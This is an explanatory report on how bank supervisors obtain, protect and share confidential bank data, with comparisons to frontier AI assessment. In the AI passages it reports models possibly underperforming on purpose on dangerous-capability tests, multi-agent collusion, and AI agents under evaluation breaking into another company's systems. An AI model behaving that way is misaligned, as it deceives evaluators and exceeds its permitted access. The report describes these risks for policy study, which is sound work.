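# How financial regulators share confidential bank data, and what frontier AI assessment could take from it

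## Why do bank supervisors and AI assessors both depend on firms' private data?

Bank supervisors are the public authorities that check whether banks could absorb losses and still repay their customers. They include the Federal Reserve and other agencies in the United States, and the European Central Bank for the largest banks in the euro area. Supervisors need facts that banks do not publish, such as which borrowers have fallen behind on their loans and how much cash a bank could raise in a bad week. Governments that want to judge the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence also need private data, because the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, hold most of the evidence on what those models can do. These companies also carry out many of the safety assessments themselves (UN News, 2026).

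In both fields, private firms hold the best evidence about a danger to the public and have reasons to keep it confidential. A bank owes its customers discretion and does not want rivals to see its loan book. It also funds loans that run for years with deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice, so news of a modest weakness can prompt enough withdrawals to make the bank fail. Supervisors therefore often want the facts to stay private too.

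An AI developer treats its training methods as trade secrets. It can also argue, with some justification, that a full record of how a model helped testers break into a computer network would help a criminal do the same. Or it may simply fear that a bad test result will cost sales or bring a lawsuit. An outsider who cannot see the material will have trouble telling whether keeping it secret protects the public or only the firm.

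### What a bank supervisor does

A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and the licence requires it to answer the supervisor's questions. The bank files regular returns, which are standard forms on its loans, its easily sold assets and its capital (the funding from its owners, which takes losses before depositors do). Examiners also visit the bank to read loan files and internal risk reports, question managers and compare the answers with the returns. The supervisor uses all this to judge the bank, often by giving it a rating, and tells the managers what to fix. If they do not, the supervisor can demand more capital, forbid dividends or, as a last resort, close the bank or ask another authority to do so.

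Confidential supervisory information is the non-public material that a supervisor obtains or produces when supervising a bank, including examination reports and ratings. Much of it starts as the bank's own records. Examiners can test a sample of loan files, but they do not rebuild a large bank's accounts from scratch. Supervisors therefore depend on the bank even though they have legal power over it. In most countries a bank that hides something commits an offence, but the supervisor may still miss it.

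### What supervisors could not see in 2008

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in some firms or markets spreads and disrupts the whole financial system. Supervisors cannot assess it just by examining each bank separately, because banks lend to one another and buy the same assets.

Even a careful supervisor can miss a risk that spans two banks. Suppose that bank A has capital of $5 billion and has lent $4 billion to bank B in another country. Bank B has bought mortgage bonds that are now losing value, and it may fail. Bank A's supervisor sees a loan to a respectable foreign bank with no payment overdue, while bank B's supervisor sees the bad bonds but may not know who would lose money if B failed. Only an authority with both banks' books would see in advance that A would lose four fifths of its capital if B failed and repaid nothing.

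Trouble can also spread between banks that have never dealt with each other. If bank C holds the same mortgage bonds as B, and B sells in a hurry, the price falls and C takes a loss as well. The danger depends on how many other banks own the same bonds, so a supervisor who looks at C alone sees a holding of ordinary size and can miss the risk.

Something like this happened on a very large scale in September 2008, when Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy. Banks became unwilling to lend to one another, partly because they could not tell who would bear the losses. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that many large banks in several countries had relied on for protection against losses on mortgage-linked securities.

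The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate national authorities and standard setters. The FSB (2013) wrote that before the crisis there was little consistent information on the links between pairs of large international institutions, or on their common exposures to particular sectors and national markets. National supervisors did collect reports on their own banks' large exposures, but definitions differed between countries, so the figures could not be combined to show the whole network. The FSB had an interest in this explanation, because it was announcing its own remedy, a common template for data on the largest banks, but the explanation fits how the crisis unfolded.

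A data gap is information that authorities need to judge systemic risk but do not collect, cannot compare or cannot share. New reporting forms can supply missing figures and common definitions can make figures comparable, but neither helps an authority whose own law forbids it to share them.

Three international bodies matter here besides the FSB. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards for banks. These standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in difficulty and reviews its members' economies and financial systems. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. It hosts the Basel Committee and the FSB and compiles statistics on international banking. None of the four supervises commercial banks,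 so they rely on national authorities or on the banks' cooperation for nearly all non-public information.

### Four steps from a bank to the public

Private facts about a bank can inform the public in four steps.

1. The firm gives data to its national supervisor. The law obliges the bank to answer, and it binds the supervisor to secrecy in return.
2. The supervisor shares some of the data with a supervisor abroad. The home supervisor is the authority where a banking group has its head office, and a host supervisor is the authority of another country where the group operates. A host may see the local subsidiary well and know little about the parent. The two sides commonly set out what they will share, and how they will protect it, in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which is usually not legally binding.
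3. National supervisors give data to an international body. Since March 2013, for example, authorities have pooled figures on the credit that major banks extend to one another in a central hub at the BIS.
4. The international body tells the public something. It may publish totals, a new standard or a judgment on a country's banks, while the figures for single banks stay behind.

The information usually becomes less detailed at each step as the audience grows. An examiner may read the file on a single loan, a foreign supervisor may receive a summary of the bank's condition, and a newspaper reader learns whether banks in general have enough capital. Under the FSB's design, reports from the BIS hub go only to participating supervisory authorities, so most of what they contain never reaches the fourth step.

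Different parties can also refuse to share data at different points. A bank has little discretion to refuse its own supervisor, but that supervisor often has wide discretion to refuse a foreign supervisor or an international body. An early refusal limits what can be shared later, since an international body cannot summarise data that no national authority collected or agreed to pass on. Public readers cannot check a published finding against the confidential data, so they have to judge it by the method and the record of the institution behind it.

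### Two international assessments of AI

AI has no equivalent of the Basel Committee or the FSB, but it has two international assessments, which are scientific reports on AI capabilities and risks written for many governments.

The older one is a series started by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. Its current edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, synthesises the scientific evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. An advisory panel included nominees of 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The independent experts had the final say over the text.

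The newer assessment comes from the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva that month. A fuller annual report is due before the next such meeting, in New York in May 2027. The Panel's mandate covers the opportunities and risks of AI but excludes military uses, and its role is to inform policy, not prescribe it. It can also issue short briefs on urgent matters. The first, in September 2026, dealt with an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Panel's announcement of that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN has no right to review or approve the findings.

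In its launch announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its members as independent of any government, company or institution. One of them, Joelle Barral, is an executive at the frontier developer Google DeepMind, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions from any government or other source, but they can still hold jobs in the industry. A member with such a job may well know things about unreleased models that the Panel has no way to use.

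The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its task as synthesising and analysing existing research. It has no examiners and receives no regulatory returns, and the mandate it describes includes no power to demand documents from a company. When the Panel states that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, it cites those developers' own published safety policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It adds that the developers define these thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Readers could look up most of the Panel's sources themselves, whereas an IMF review of a country's banks can draw on figures its readers are not allowed to see.

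### What governments get to see

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in its July 2026 report why measurement of AI lags behind AI itself. The first reason it gives is that companies have information that society lacks. Developers can examine their systems in ways nobody else can, and the companies being evaluated also largely design the evaluation methods. Some laws require disclosures, but beyond those, the Panel found, "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Without rigorous assessment by independent third parties, it concluded, assurance that a model is safe depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

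This finding is the judgment of a broad group of experts, and it is consistent with their other findings that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and make many decisions about safeguards and release internally. But the Panel gave no figures for the finding itself, such as how often governments had asked for data or how often a developer had refused. It cites one source for the passage, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the Panel, and at least three other Panel members helped write the report, so the two assessments are not separate confirmations of the finding. The word "primarily" also allows for the material that developers must hand over by law and for what some governments obtain through voluntary agreements with them.

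The Panel points to medicines and aircraft as a model of independent assessment, where outsiders examine a product before anyone may sell it. Bank supervisors instead watch businesses that change every day, and they have to worry about connections between firms as well as the soundness of each. The Panel expects a similar problem with AI agents, which are systems that act towards a goal with little human oversight. It warns that interactions between many agents can create new systemic risks, including collusion, and that testing one agent at a time cannot detect these risks.

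Banks sometimes tidy their balance sheets before a reporting date, and examiners know to look for it. An AI model, unlike a loan file, may itself be able to tell a test from ordinary use. The Panel warns that it could then perform below its real ability on tests for dangerous capabilities, whether or not a person instructed it to, so even a developer that shares every score in good faith may pass on misleading evidence. One response is to examine the model's internal activity while it works, for instance with a program that estimates whether its answers are honest. Outsiders can check such methods on closed models only if the developer gives a trusted evaluator access to more than test results. Many governments would struggle to use that access today because, according to the Panel, most of them lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology, even in advanced economies.

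## Which facts about a bank are public, and which stay with its supervisor?

A large bank must publish its accounts, its capital ratios and a set of standard tables that investors can use to compare it with other banks. It must tell its supervisor far more, and the law keeps most of that extra material private. In the United States, a bank is not even allowed to publish the rating its supervisor gave it.

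### The duty to answer and the duty to keep quiet

Three federal agencies share most bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System.

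An OCC examiner can look into any of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) can demand documents, interview staff and inspect premises, and it can fine a bank up to 10% of its yearly turnover for breaking EU banking rules. The threat of losing its licence also gives a bank reason to cooperate.

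In return, the supervisor has to keep what it learns confidential. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but its eighth exemption covers material contained in, or related to, examination reports and similar reports on financial institutions. The exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but doesn't require it to. The ban on disclosure comes from each agency's own regulations. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) includes letters between examiners and the bank, and anything derived from an examination report, in its definition of confidential supervisory information. Federal Reserve staff may not show this material to outsiders unless the rules allow it.

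The bank must also keep supervisory information confidential. Under the Federal Reserve's *§ 261.20 General*, this information remains the property of the Federal Reserve Board wherever it is held, and a bank generally needs written permission from the Board's General Counsel to share it. The bank can still publish its own business records, such as a business plan on its computers, even though the copy in the Federal Reserve's files is confidential.

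Some results of supervision become public. US agencies must publish their final enforcement orders against banks and part of each examination of how a bank serves poorer neighbourhoods. A draft settlement stays secret until the agency and the bank have both signed it. The Federal Reserve must also release any part of a record that it can separate from the confidential parts. It can use an exemption to withhold information only where it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure or where another law forbids disclosure.

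EU law imposes a similar duty of professional secrecy. The directive on bank supervision forbids supervisors and their present and former staff from revealing confidential information, except in summaries that cannot be used to identify individual banks. It also makes exceptions for criminal cases and for some court proceedings after a bank has gone bankrupt.

In June 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the scope of the matching confidentiality duty in the law on investment firms. Ewald Baumeister had lost money with Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that turned out to be a fraud, and he asked the German regulator, BaFin, for its papers on the firm. The court held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not already public and its release would be likely to harm the firm, somebody else or the working of supervision. Business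 secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless the firm shows that they still matter to its commercial position.

The court did not apply the five-year rule to information about a supervisor's methods and strategy. A supervisor can therefore go on withholding the papers that would be most useful for understanding how it worked, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether it did its job.

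### What the Basel standards put on each side

The Basel Committee's standards have three parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 uses formulas to set every bank's minimum capital. Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of an individual bank, covering risks that the formulas miss and the quality of the bank's management. Pillar 3 is a set of standard tables that each bank publishes about itself.

Pillar 3 tables can be quite detailed. The Basel Committee's *Macroprudential supervisory measures*, a chapter of the disclosure standards, requires any bank with total exposures above €200 billion to publish at least 13 indicators every year, including its claims on other countries, its lending to other financial firms and the payments it handles. Regulators use these indicators to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital because their failure would harm the wider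 system. The published figures must match those the bank gave its supervisor for that exercise, so outsiders and supervisors see the same data for these indicators.

Pillar 2 is mostly private, but the ECB now publishes one important result of it, each bank's Pillar 2 requirement. This is the capital that the bank must hold by law on top of the Pillar 1 minimum. The ECB sets it each year and lists it on its website. The ECB also gives most banks Pillar 2 guidance, a further amount that it would like them to hold as a cushion for a downturn. The guidance is not legally binding, and the ECB publishes only averages of it across the banks it supervises.

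BNP Paribas, the largest bank in the euro area, shows where the line falls.

| Fact about BNP Paribas | Can an outsider see it? | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratios | Yes | The bank's Pillar 3 reports |
| Size, foreign claims and other G-SIB indicators | Yes | A yearly Pillar 3 table |
| Pillar 2 requirement | Yes | The ECB's list and the bank's own reports |
| Pillar 2 guidance | Not from the ECB | The supervisor's decision on the bank |
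| The supervisor's overall score for the bank | No | The same decision |
| Findings of on-site inspections | No | Reports and letters to the bank |
| Condition of a single customer's loan | No | The bank's files, open to inspectors |

Unpublished guidance can change how safe a bank looks. If a bank's published requirements and buffers add up to 10% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets counted according to their risk) and it has capital of 10.8%, an outsider sees 0.8 points to spare. But if the supervisor has also given the bank guidance of 1.2 points, the bank needs 11.2% to meet it and is 0.4 points short. The ECB handles guidance differently from binding requirements and buffers because a bank that falls below the binding amount faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses, which investors need to be able to predict. A bank that dips into its guidance gets closer attention from the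 supervisor and some time to recover.

Supervisors in Europe and the United States also publish individual banks' results from some stress tests, so the line between confidential Pillar 2 information and public information is less clear than in the Basel scheme.

### Why keep a supervisor's findings secret?

Supervisors usually give two reasons for keeping their criticism of a bank confidential, and the OCC (2026) gave both when it proposed new disclosure rules that August. The first is that disclosure could cause a run on the bank. The second is that examiners would soften criticism that might become public, and bankers would be more careful about what they told examiners.

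Secrecy can make a bank more candid even though it already has to answer its examiners, because that legal duty works best for questions an examiner knows to ask. A risk manager who privately doubts the bank's model for predicting withdrawals can answer every question truthfully and never mention the doubt. Secrecy makes the doubt less risky to mention. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, and the OCC offered its own experience but no measurements.

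Four economists, Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström and Guillermo Ordoñez, went further in *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017). In their model, secrecy about a bank's loans is what makes its deposits useful as money. The mechanism is easier to follow with small numbers, which are not the paper's own:

1. Ana deposits $100 on Monday and will need exactly $100 on Tuesday. The bank lends her money to a firm that will repay either $120 or $90 on Wednesday, with equal chances.
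2. On Tuesday Ben deposits $100, and the bank uses it to pay Ana.
3. The bank promises Ben $110 on Wednesday if the firm repays in full. If it does not, Ben gets the $90. On average he gets his $100 back, so he accepts.

If everybody learns on Tuesday that the firm is in trouble, Ben will pay Ana no more than $90, and she will be $10 short on the day she needs the money. As long as nobody knows, Ana can rely on her $100, and Ben, who can wait, bears the risk.

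The arrangement depends on Ben being unable to find out easily how the loan is doing. If he can, he will stay away whenever the news is bad, and if many depositors do the same, the bank faces a run. This gives a bank a reason to make loans that outsiders find hard to value, such as loans to small businesses. The basic model leaves out managers who make worse loans because no depositor is watching. Real banks have such managers, and the more a country keeps from depositors, the more it relies on its supervisor to watch them.

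The same secrecy also hides the supervisor's failures. Outsiders cannot tell whether examiners missed a problem or found it and did nothing, because the evidence is in legally protected files. The OCC conceded part of this in its proposal, writing that its current rules hinder government accountability.

Secrecy can also make faults harder to fix. Many small US banks rely on technology companies to sign up customers and screen payments. When examiners find a fault in one of these companies' systems, the bank may be unable to show the company what they wrote. *Modernizing Supervisory Information Sharing* compares the result to charades, in which the bank hints at the problem and the company guesses. Kayce Seifert, who wrote the paper, used to work at the FDIC and is now a lawyer at Mercury, a technology company that offers banking through partner banks, so her employer would gain from looser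 rules. She wants banks to be free to share the relevant parts of examination reports with partners that have signed confidentiality agreements, but she does not want the reports made public.

### What the Silicon Valley Bank files showed

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion the day before, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on the morning of the 10th. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the review. The Federal Reserve also released examination letters and ratings that it would normally have kept secret.

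The files gave critics of secrecy plenty of evidence. In November 2021 examiners had found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for a sudden loss of cash. In August 2022 they rated its governance and controls deficient and began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs, but they had still not issued it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did see. Outsiders could not have made that criticism in 2022, when it might have helped, because the files were still confidential.

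It is less clear that publishing the findings would have saved the bank. Most of its deposits were above the FDIC's insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first bad sign. The files don't show whether publishing the November 2021 letter at once would have made the bank repair its plans while interest rates were low and its bonds had not yet lost much value, or started the run sixteen months sooner.

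The run began with public information. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Its published accounts already showed that other bonds, which it meant to hold to maturity, were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, while its shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. Keeping examination findings secret therefore did not prevent a run, and most depositors failed to leave in good time even though a large loss had been published. Anyone who expects depositors to discipline banks once they have the facts has to explain why these depositors waited. They may not have read the notes to the accounts, where the loss was reported, or they may have assumed that the government would protect them, as it eventually did.

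The release was limited as evidence because the Federal Reserve was judging its own work and chose which papers to publish. Michelle Bowman, one of its governors, objected at the time that Barr had overseen the review alone, and she called for an independent one. If the release made other banks less frank with their examiners, the effect would be hard to detect, because only those examiners would be in a position to notice.

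Bowman later used secret ratings in an argument of her own. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Says Big Banks’ Secret Ratings Will Be Reviewed* (2025) reports that in June 2025, when she was about to take over as vice chair for supervision, she complained of an "odd mismatch" at the biggest banks. Two thirds of them had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most met every supervisory expectation for capital and liquidity. A month later, in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Bowman (2025) announced a plan to change which banks count as "well managed".

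The mismatch may mean that examiners were too harsh, or that they had found weaknesses that capital ratios do not reflect, as they had at Silicon Valley Bank, where the main capital ratio was about 12% at the end of 2022. To judge which, an outsider would need to know which banks had poor ratings and why, but the Federal Reserve publishes only the totals. Outsiders face the same difficulty in a newer dispute. In October 2026 the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, defended a rule that narrows what examiners can criticise, saying that it would focus oversight and not water it down (Jon Hill, 2026, *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*). The examination reports that would help to test this claim are confidential.

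### Who gains from the new US secrecy rules?

US agencies have started to loosen their secrecy rules, mainly for the benefit of banks and the firms they deal with. In 2020 the Federal Reserve stopped requiring banks to get approval before sharing supervisory information with consultants and other contractors. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed the first major revision of its own rules in about 30 years. *Disclosure of Information* (2026) would let banks share confidential information for business purposes with their lawyers, majority shareholders, some service providers and possible merger partners, without prior approval but under confidentiality agreements.

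The OCC followed in August with a plan of the same kind. A national bank could share supervisory information without approval with six groups:

- its affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it
- its service providers
- a candidate for a senior executive post
- a possible merger partner
- that partner's US lawyers and consultants
- trade associations and other non-profit bodies, which could combine anonymised information from several banks or use it to lobby for their members

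The merger provision addresses a long-standing industry complaint. A bank that wants to buy another may find out only late in the deal, or after it, that examiners had serious concerns about the target. The OCC said that firms' need for this information gives them an incentive to skirt the present rules. Under its proposal, to see the information a buyer would have to be negotiating in good faith, sign a confidentiality agreement and give up any legal claim against the OCC over the information's accuracy.

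Not every change would loosen the rules. In *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the law firm Simpson Thacher points out that the OCC's plan would require service providers to accept OCC examination and enforcement, which could make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. The OCC's present rule already lets banks share information with their lawyers and auditors. A law firm has a stake in this point, but the proposed text supports it.

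The public would get much less. The OCC would normally release a record that is at least 25 years old when somebody asks for it, unless an exemption applies and the agency also finds good cause to refuse. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved have left and the old criticism has little bearing on the bank today. This would help historians, but a letter that an examiner wrote in 2021 would not come out under this rule until 2046, too late to correct a supervisor who was making a mistake. The OCC asked whether a different age limit would strike a better balance, and whether it should anonymise the records first.

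The OCC also wants to delete a reference to criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. It regards the reference as legally doubtful and thinks it discourages banks from sharing information they are allowed to share. The OCC could still refer a leak to prosecutors, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

Neither plan is final. Comments on the OCC's plan closed on 5 October 2026, and *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extended the FDIC's deadline to the same day. The Federal Reserve had not proposed matching changes when Simpson Thacher wrote in August, so a banking group supervised by more than one agency could face different rules for similar documents.

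### What if somebody hacks the supervisor?

All these rules depend on the supervisor being able to keep its files safe. In February 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder had got into its email system. The agency later told Congress that the incident had led to unauthorised access to highly sensitive information, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). The Treasury, the OCC's parent department, had discovered a breach of its own in December 2024.

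A breach at a supervisor can do more damage than one at a single bank, because the supervisor holds files on many banks. Some of these files would also help an attacker, since examiners ask for diagrams of a bank's computer network and for the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in and write down how they did it.

On 16 July 2026 the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC announced a common approach in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. They promised to tell affected banks about a material compromise of supervisory information within 72 hours of establishing that it had probably happened and which banks were involved. A bank can also identify a document as highly sensitive before examiners collect it. The examiners will then consider reading it at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary.

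The industry wanted more, and that month the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) published *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). The Independent Banker's *ICBA, others issue best practices for sharing sensitive information* lists the trade association for community banks among the groups behind this joint paper. The groups asked regulators to stop relying on uploads and encrypted email for sensitive files. A bank would keep the file on its own system, let the examiner view it there, and block copying and downloading. For some matters, it would only brief the examiner aloud.

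The main proposal is a sensible answer to the breaches, because fewer copies give a thief fewer places to look. The groups went much further, arguing that penetration-test results, detailed network diagrams and the locations of data centres should never leave the bank, and that an examiner's need to see plans for replacing senior managers does not justify the risk of a leak. Yet an examiner who wants to know whether a bank can withstand an attack has good reason to read the penetration test itself, since a summary comes from the people whose work is being examined.

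Viewing a file on the bank's system also has drawbacks. The system would record what the examiner opened, which could show the bank where the examination was heading. The examiner would also have notes but no copy. If the bank later failed, a review like the one in 2023 would have less original evidence to work from, and the bank's own records might be harder to retrieve by then. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC therefore still let examiners obtain a document for the supervisory record after viewing it, if they need it and their superiors agree. A bank can raise objections with the agency, but the statement gives it no right that it could enforce in court.

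## How do supervisors in different countries share facts about one bank?

A bank with offices in twenty countries has a supervisor in each country. The home supervisor is responsible for the whole group, and each host supervisor is responsible for the offices in its own country. They share what they know mainly through memoranda of understanding (MoUs) and supervisory colleges. A supervisory college is a standing group of the home and host supervisors of one international banking group.

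### How bank failures shaped the rules

In 1974 the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, upset currency markets in several countries. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by setting up the Basel Committee. According to the Committee's own history, one early aim was to ensure that no bank escaped supervision by operating abroad. Its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, set out guidelines on how national authorities should cooperate.

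Banco Ambrosiano of Milan failed in 1982, and its Luxembourg holding company defaulted on loans from foreign banks. *New bank plan*, a newspaper report from that August, put the default at up to $500 million. Luxembourg had not supervised the company as a bank because it was legally only a holding company. Watanabe concludes in *バーゼル銀行監督委員会を通じた銀行監督における国際協力の発展*, a Japanese history of the Committee, that the affair exposed weaknesses in cooperation under the Concordat and led to its revision.

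The revised Concordat, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983), says that every foreign office of a bank must be adequately supervised. It divides the work by the office's legal form. A branch is part of the parent bank, so the home supervisor has the main responsibility for its solvency (whether its assets cover its debts), while the host supervisor normally watches its liquidity (whether it can pay on time). For a subsidiary, which is a separate company, the host also watches liquidity, but the two supervisors share responsibility for solvency.

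The 1983 text also says that a host should immediately tell the home supervisor about any serious problem in a local office. The home supervisor should tell the host about problems at the parent that are likely to affect that office, but the text does not say "immediately" here.

Supervisory colleges came later. The Basel Committee's *Home-host information sharing for effective Basel II implementation* (2006) described them as working groups that supervisors formed when needed, mostly to coordinate new capital rules. After the crisis began in 2007, supervisors also used some colleges for contingency planning, as the draft of the Basel Committee's *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges* (2010) noted. The Basel Committee (2010) issued the final version that October. Its *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) gave more emphasis to contact between meetings and asked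 home supervisors to be open about how they choose members. By June 2017, more than 60 banking groups had a college.

### Who is invited, and what do they learn?

The home supervisor convenes the college, chooses its members and decides what each group of members receives. The current guidance, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), warns that members may share less as a college grows. Many home supervisors therefore run a small core college and a larger universal one, and some add a regional college. Banks whose failure would do wide damage also have a crisis management group.

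| Forum | Usual members | What they usually discuss or receive |
|---|---|---|
| Core college | The home supervisor and the hosts of the group's most important operations, often three to ten authorities | Detailed risk assessments, and capital and liquidity plans |
| Regional college | Supervisors from one part of the world | Regional risks, usually in less detail than in the core college |
| Universal college | A wider set of hosts, though not always all of them | The group's general risk profile, its governance and how each authority supervises it |
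| Crisis management group | Supervisors, central banks, finance ministries, deposit insurers and the authorities that deal with failing banks, from the countries that matter most | Plans for rescuing the bank or winding it down |

Home supervisors can adapt the supervisory college arrangement to each bank. HSBC's British supervisor runs a college for the group, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority set up a regional one for HSBC's large subsidiary in Hong Kong. In 2017 Wells Fargo had no college, although it was a global systemically important bank, because it did most of its business in the United States.

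At a college meeting, each supervisor typically presents its view of the bank's operations in its own country and its plans for the coming year. The bank's managers may attend part of the meeting to explain their strategy. Supervisors can agree to inspect something together, such as a model the bank uses to calculate its capital. The college doesn't normally take decisions, and each authority keeps its own legal responsibilities. However, European Union law requires supervisors in a college to seek joint decisions on a group's capital and liquidity.

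Core colleges of the largest banks should meet at least once a year. Between meetings, the home supervisor can share news through calls, newsletters and a secure website, and it should not hold back important developments until the next meeting. A host supervisor outside the core college depends heavily on these updates because it misses the most detailed discussions.

A crisis management group prepares for the point at which a bank may no longer be viable, whereas the college deals with the bank while it is still a going concern. The group plans for resolution, in which public authorities restructure or wind down a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. The FSB called for such groups in 2011. The Basel Committee admits that it is not always clear when responsibility should pass from the college to the crisis group. This uncertainty could matter a good deal because a bank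 can lose its depositors in days.

### Why the home supervisor may see less reason to share

Suppose a banking group with $1 trillion in assets owns a subsidiary with $15 billion, in a country whose whole banking system has $50 billion. The subsidiary makes up 1.5% of the group but 30% of the local market. A home supervisor that picks core members by their share of the group will leave out the host country's supervisor, although that country's economy could suffer badly if the parent failed. The Basel Committee raised this problem in 2006, when the largest retail bank in several countries already belonged to a foreign group.

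Under the guidance, the home supervisor should now consider a subsidiary's importance in its local market when choosing members, but it may not know how important the subsidiary is. The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) therefore tells home and host supervisors to discuss this, and to share enough information even about offices that neither considers significant.

The home supervisor also has a reason to keep quiet when the parent is in trouble. A host supervisor that hears early may order the subsidiary to stop sending cash abroad. That would protect local depositors but could deprive the parent of money it needs to survive. If the home supervisor waits, the risk shifts to those depositors, because the parent may draw cash out of the subsidiary before the host has any warning.

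The 2026 guidance only partly resolves this conflict. It tells the home supervisor to inform the host immediately if it has doubts about the integrity or management of the local office. It says hosts should also know about significant problems at head office, but only "to the extent possible".

### What does a memorandum of understanding promise?

An annex to the Basel Committee's 2014 principles lists what an MoU should contain. Suppose a Canadian bank owns a bank in Chile, and the Canadian supervisor wants to read what Chilean examiners have written about the Chilean bank.

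The Canadian supervisor would normally ask for the report in writing, though in an emergency it could telephone first and confirm in writing later. It should be ready to explain why it needs the report. If the Chilean supervisor sends it, the Canadian supervisor may use it only for lawful supervisory purposes. For instance, it could use the report to demand more capital from the parent bank, but not to help the finance ministry in a trade dispute.

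The two sides must also protect information to an equivalent standard. Canadian staff need a legal duty to keep the report secret, and Chile should be satisfied that Canada's rules are about as strict as its own. The Committee advises supervisors to consider the other side's record of keeping information confidential as well, because leaks can happen despite a strict secrecy law. Each authority remains bound by its own country's secrecy law.

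If a third authority, say in Peru, asks the Canadian supervisor for the report, the Canadians should first seek Chile's agreement. Chile can attach conditions, such as a promise that Peru will keep the report confidential. This clause makes sharing safer, because the recipient should not pass the report on without the owner's knowledge.

A court order is harder to deal with. If Canadian law compels the supervisor to hand over the report, the supervisor should promptly tell Chile what it must release and why. If Chile asks, the supervisor should also do its best in court to keep the report confidential, as far as the law allows. Chile has no guarantee that this will work, so each authority should tell the other in advance when its law might force it to disclose.

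The Canadian supervisor may also want to visit the Chilean bank. It should first read the reports that Chilean examiners have, then give notice of its visit and explain what it wants to examine. The host supervisor should allow the inspection and may send its own staff. Under the Basel Committee's current guidance, the host can ask the visitors to promise that they will use what they find for specific supervisory purposes. It can also tell them which information it normally restricts, such as customer names. The guidance also allows host examiners to inspect the most sensitive files themselves and then discuss the results with the visitors.

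If home examiners find evidence of a serious crime under their own country's law during such a visit, they may have to report it to prosecutors at home immediately, whatever the MoU says about consent. The guidance asks them only to tell the host supervisor that they intend to report it.

The Committee's list contains no general right to refuse a request, but it says that an MoU cannot override national law, so Chile could withhold customers' names if its privacy law required it. Actual agreements often also allow refusal on grounds such as national security or the public interest. Supervisors can also delay or send less than the other side hoped for, and a promise to cooperate does little to prevent that.

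### Why would anybody keep a promise that no court enforces?

The Basel Committee calls an MoU a promise of intent. If Canada broke the agreement, Chile could not sue for damages, but it could stop sending information. Other authorities might do the same if they heard about the breach. Supervisors deal with one another for decades and over many banks, so a reputation for leaking would hurt a supervisor.

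Although the MoU itself is not enforceable, a Canadian official who leaked the report would break Canada's legal duty of secrecy. Many countries allow a supervisor to send confidential files abroad only if the recipient is bound to protect them. The MoU records that this condition is met, so staff don't have to check again for every request.

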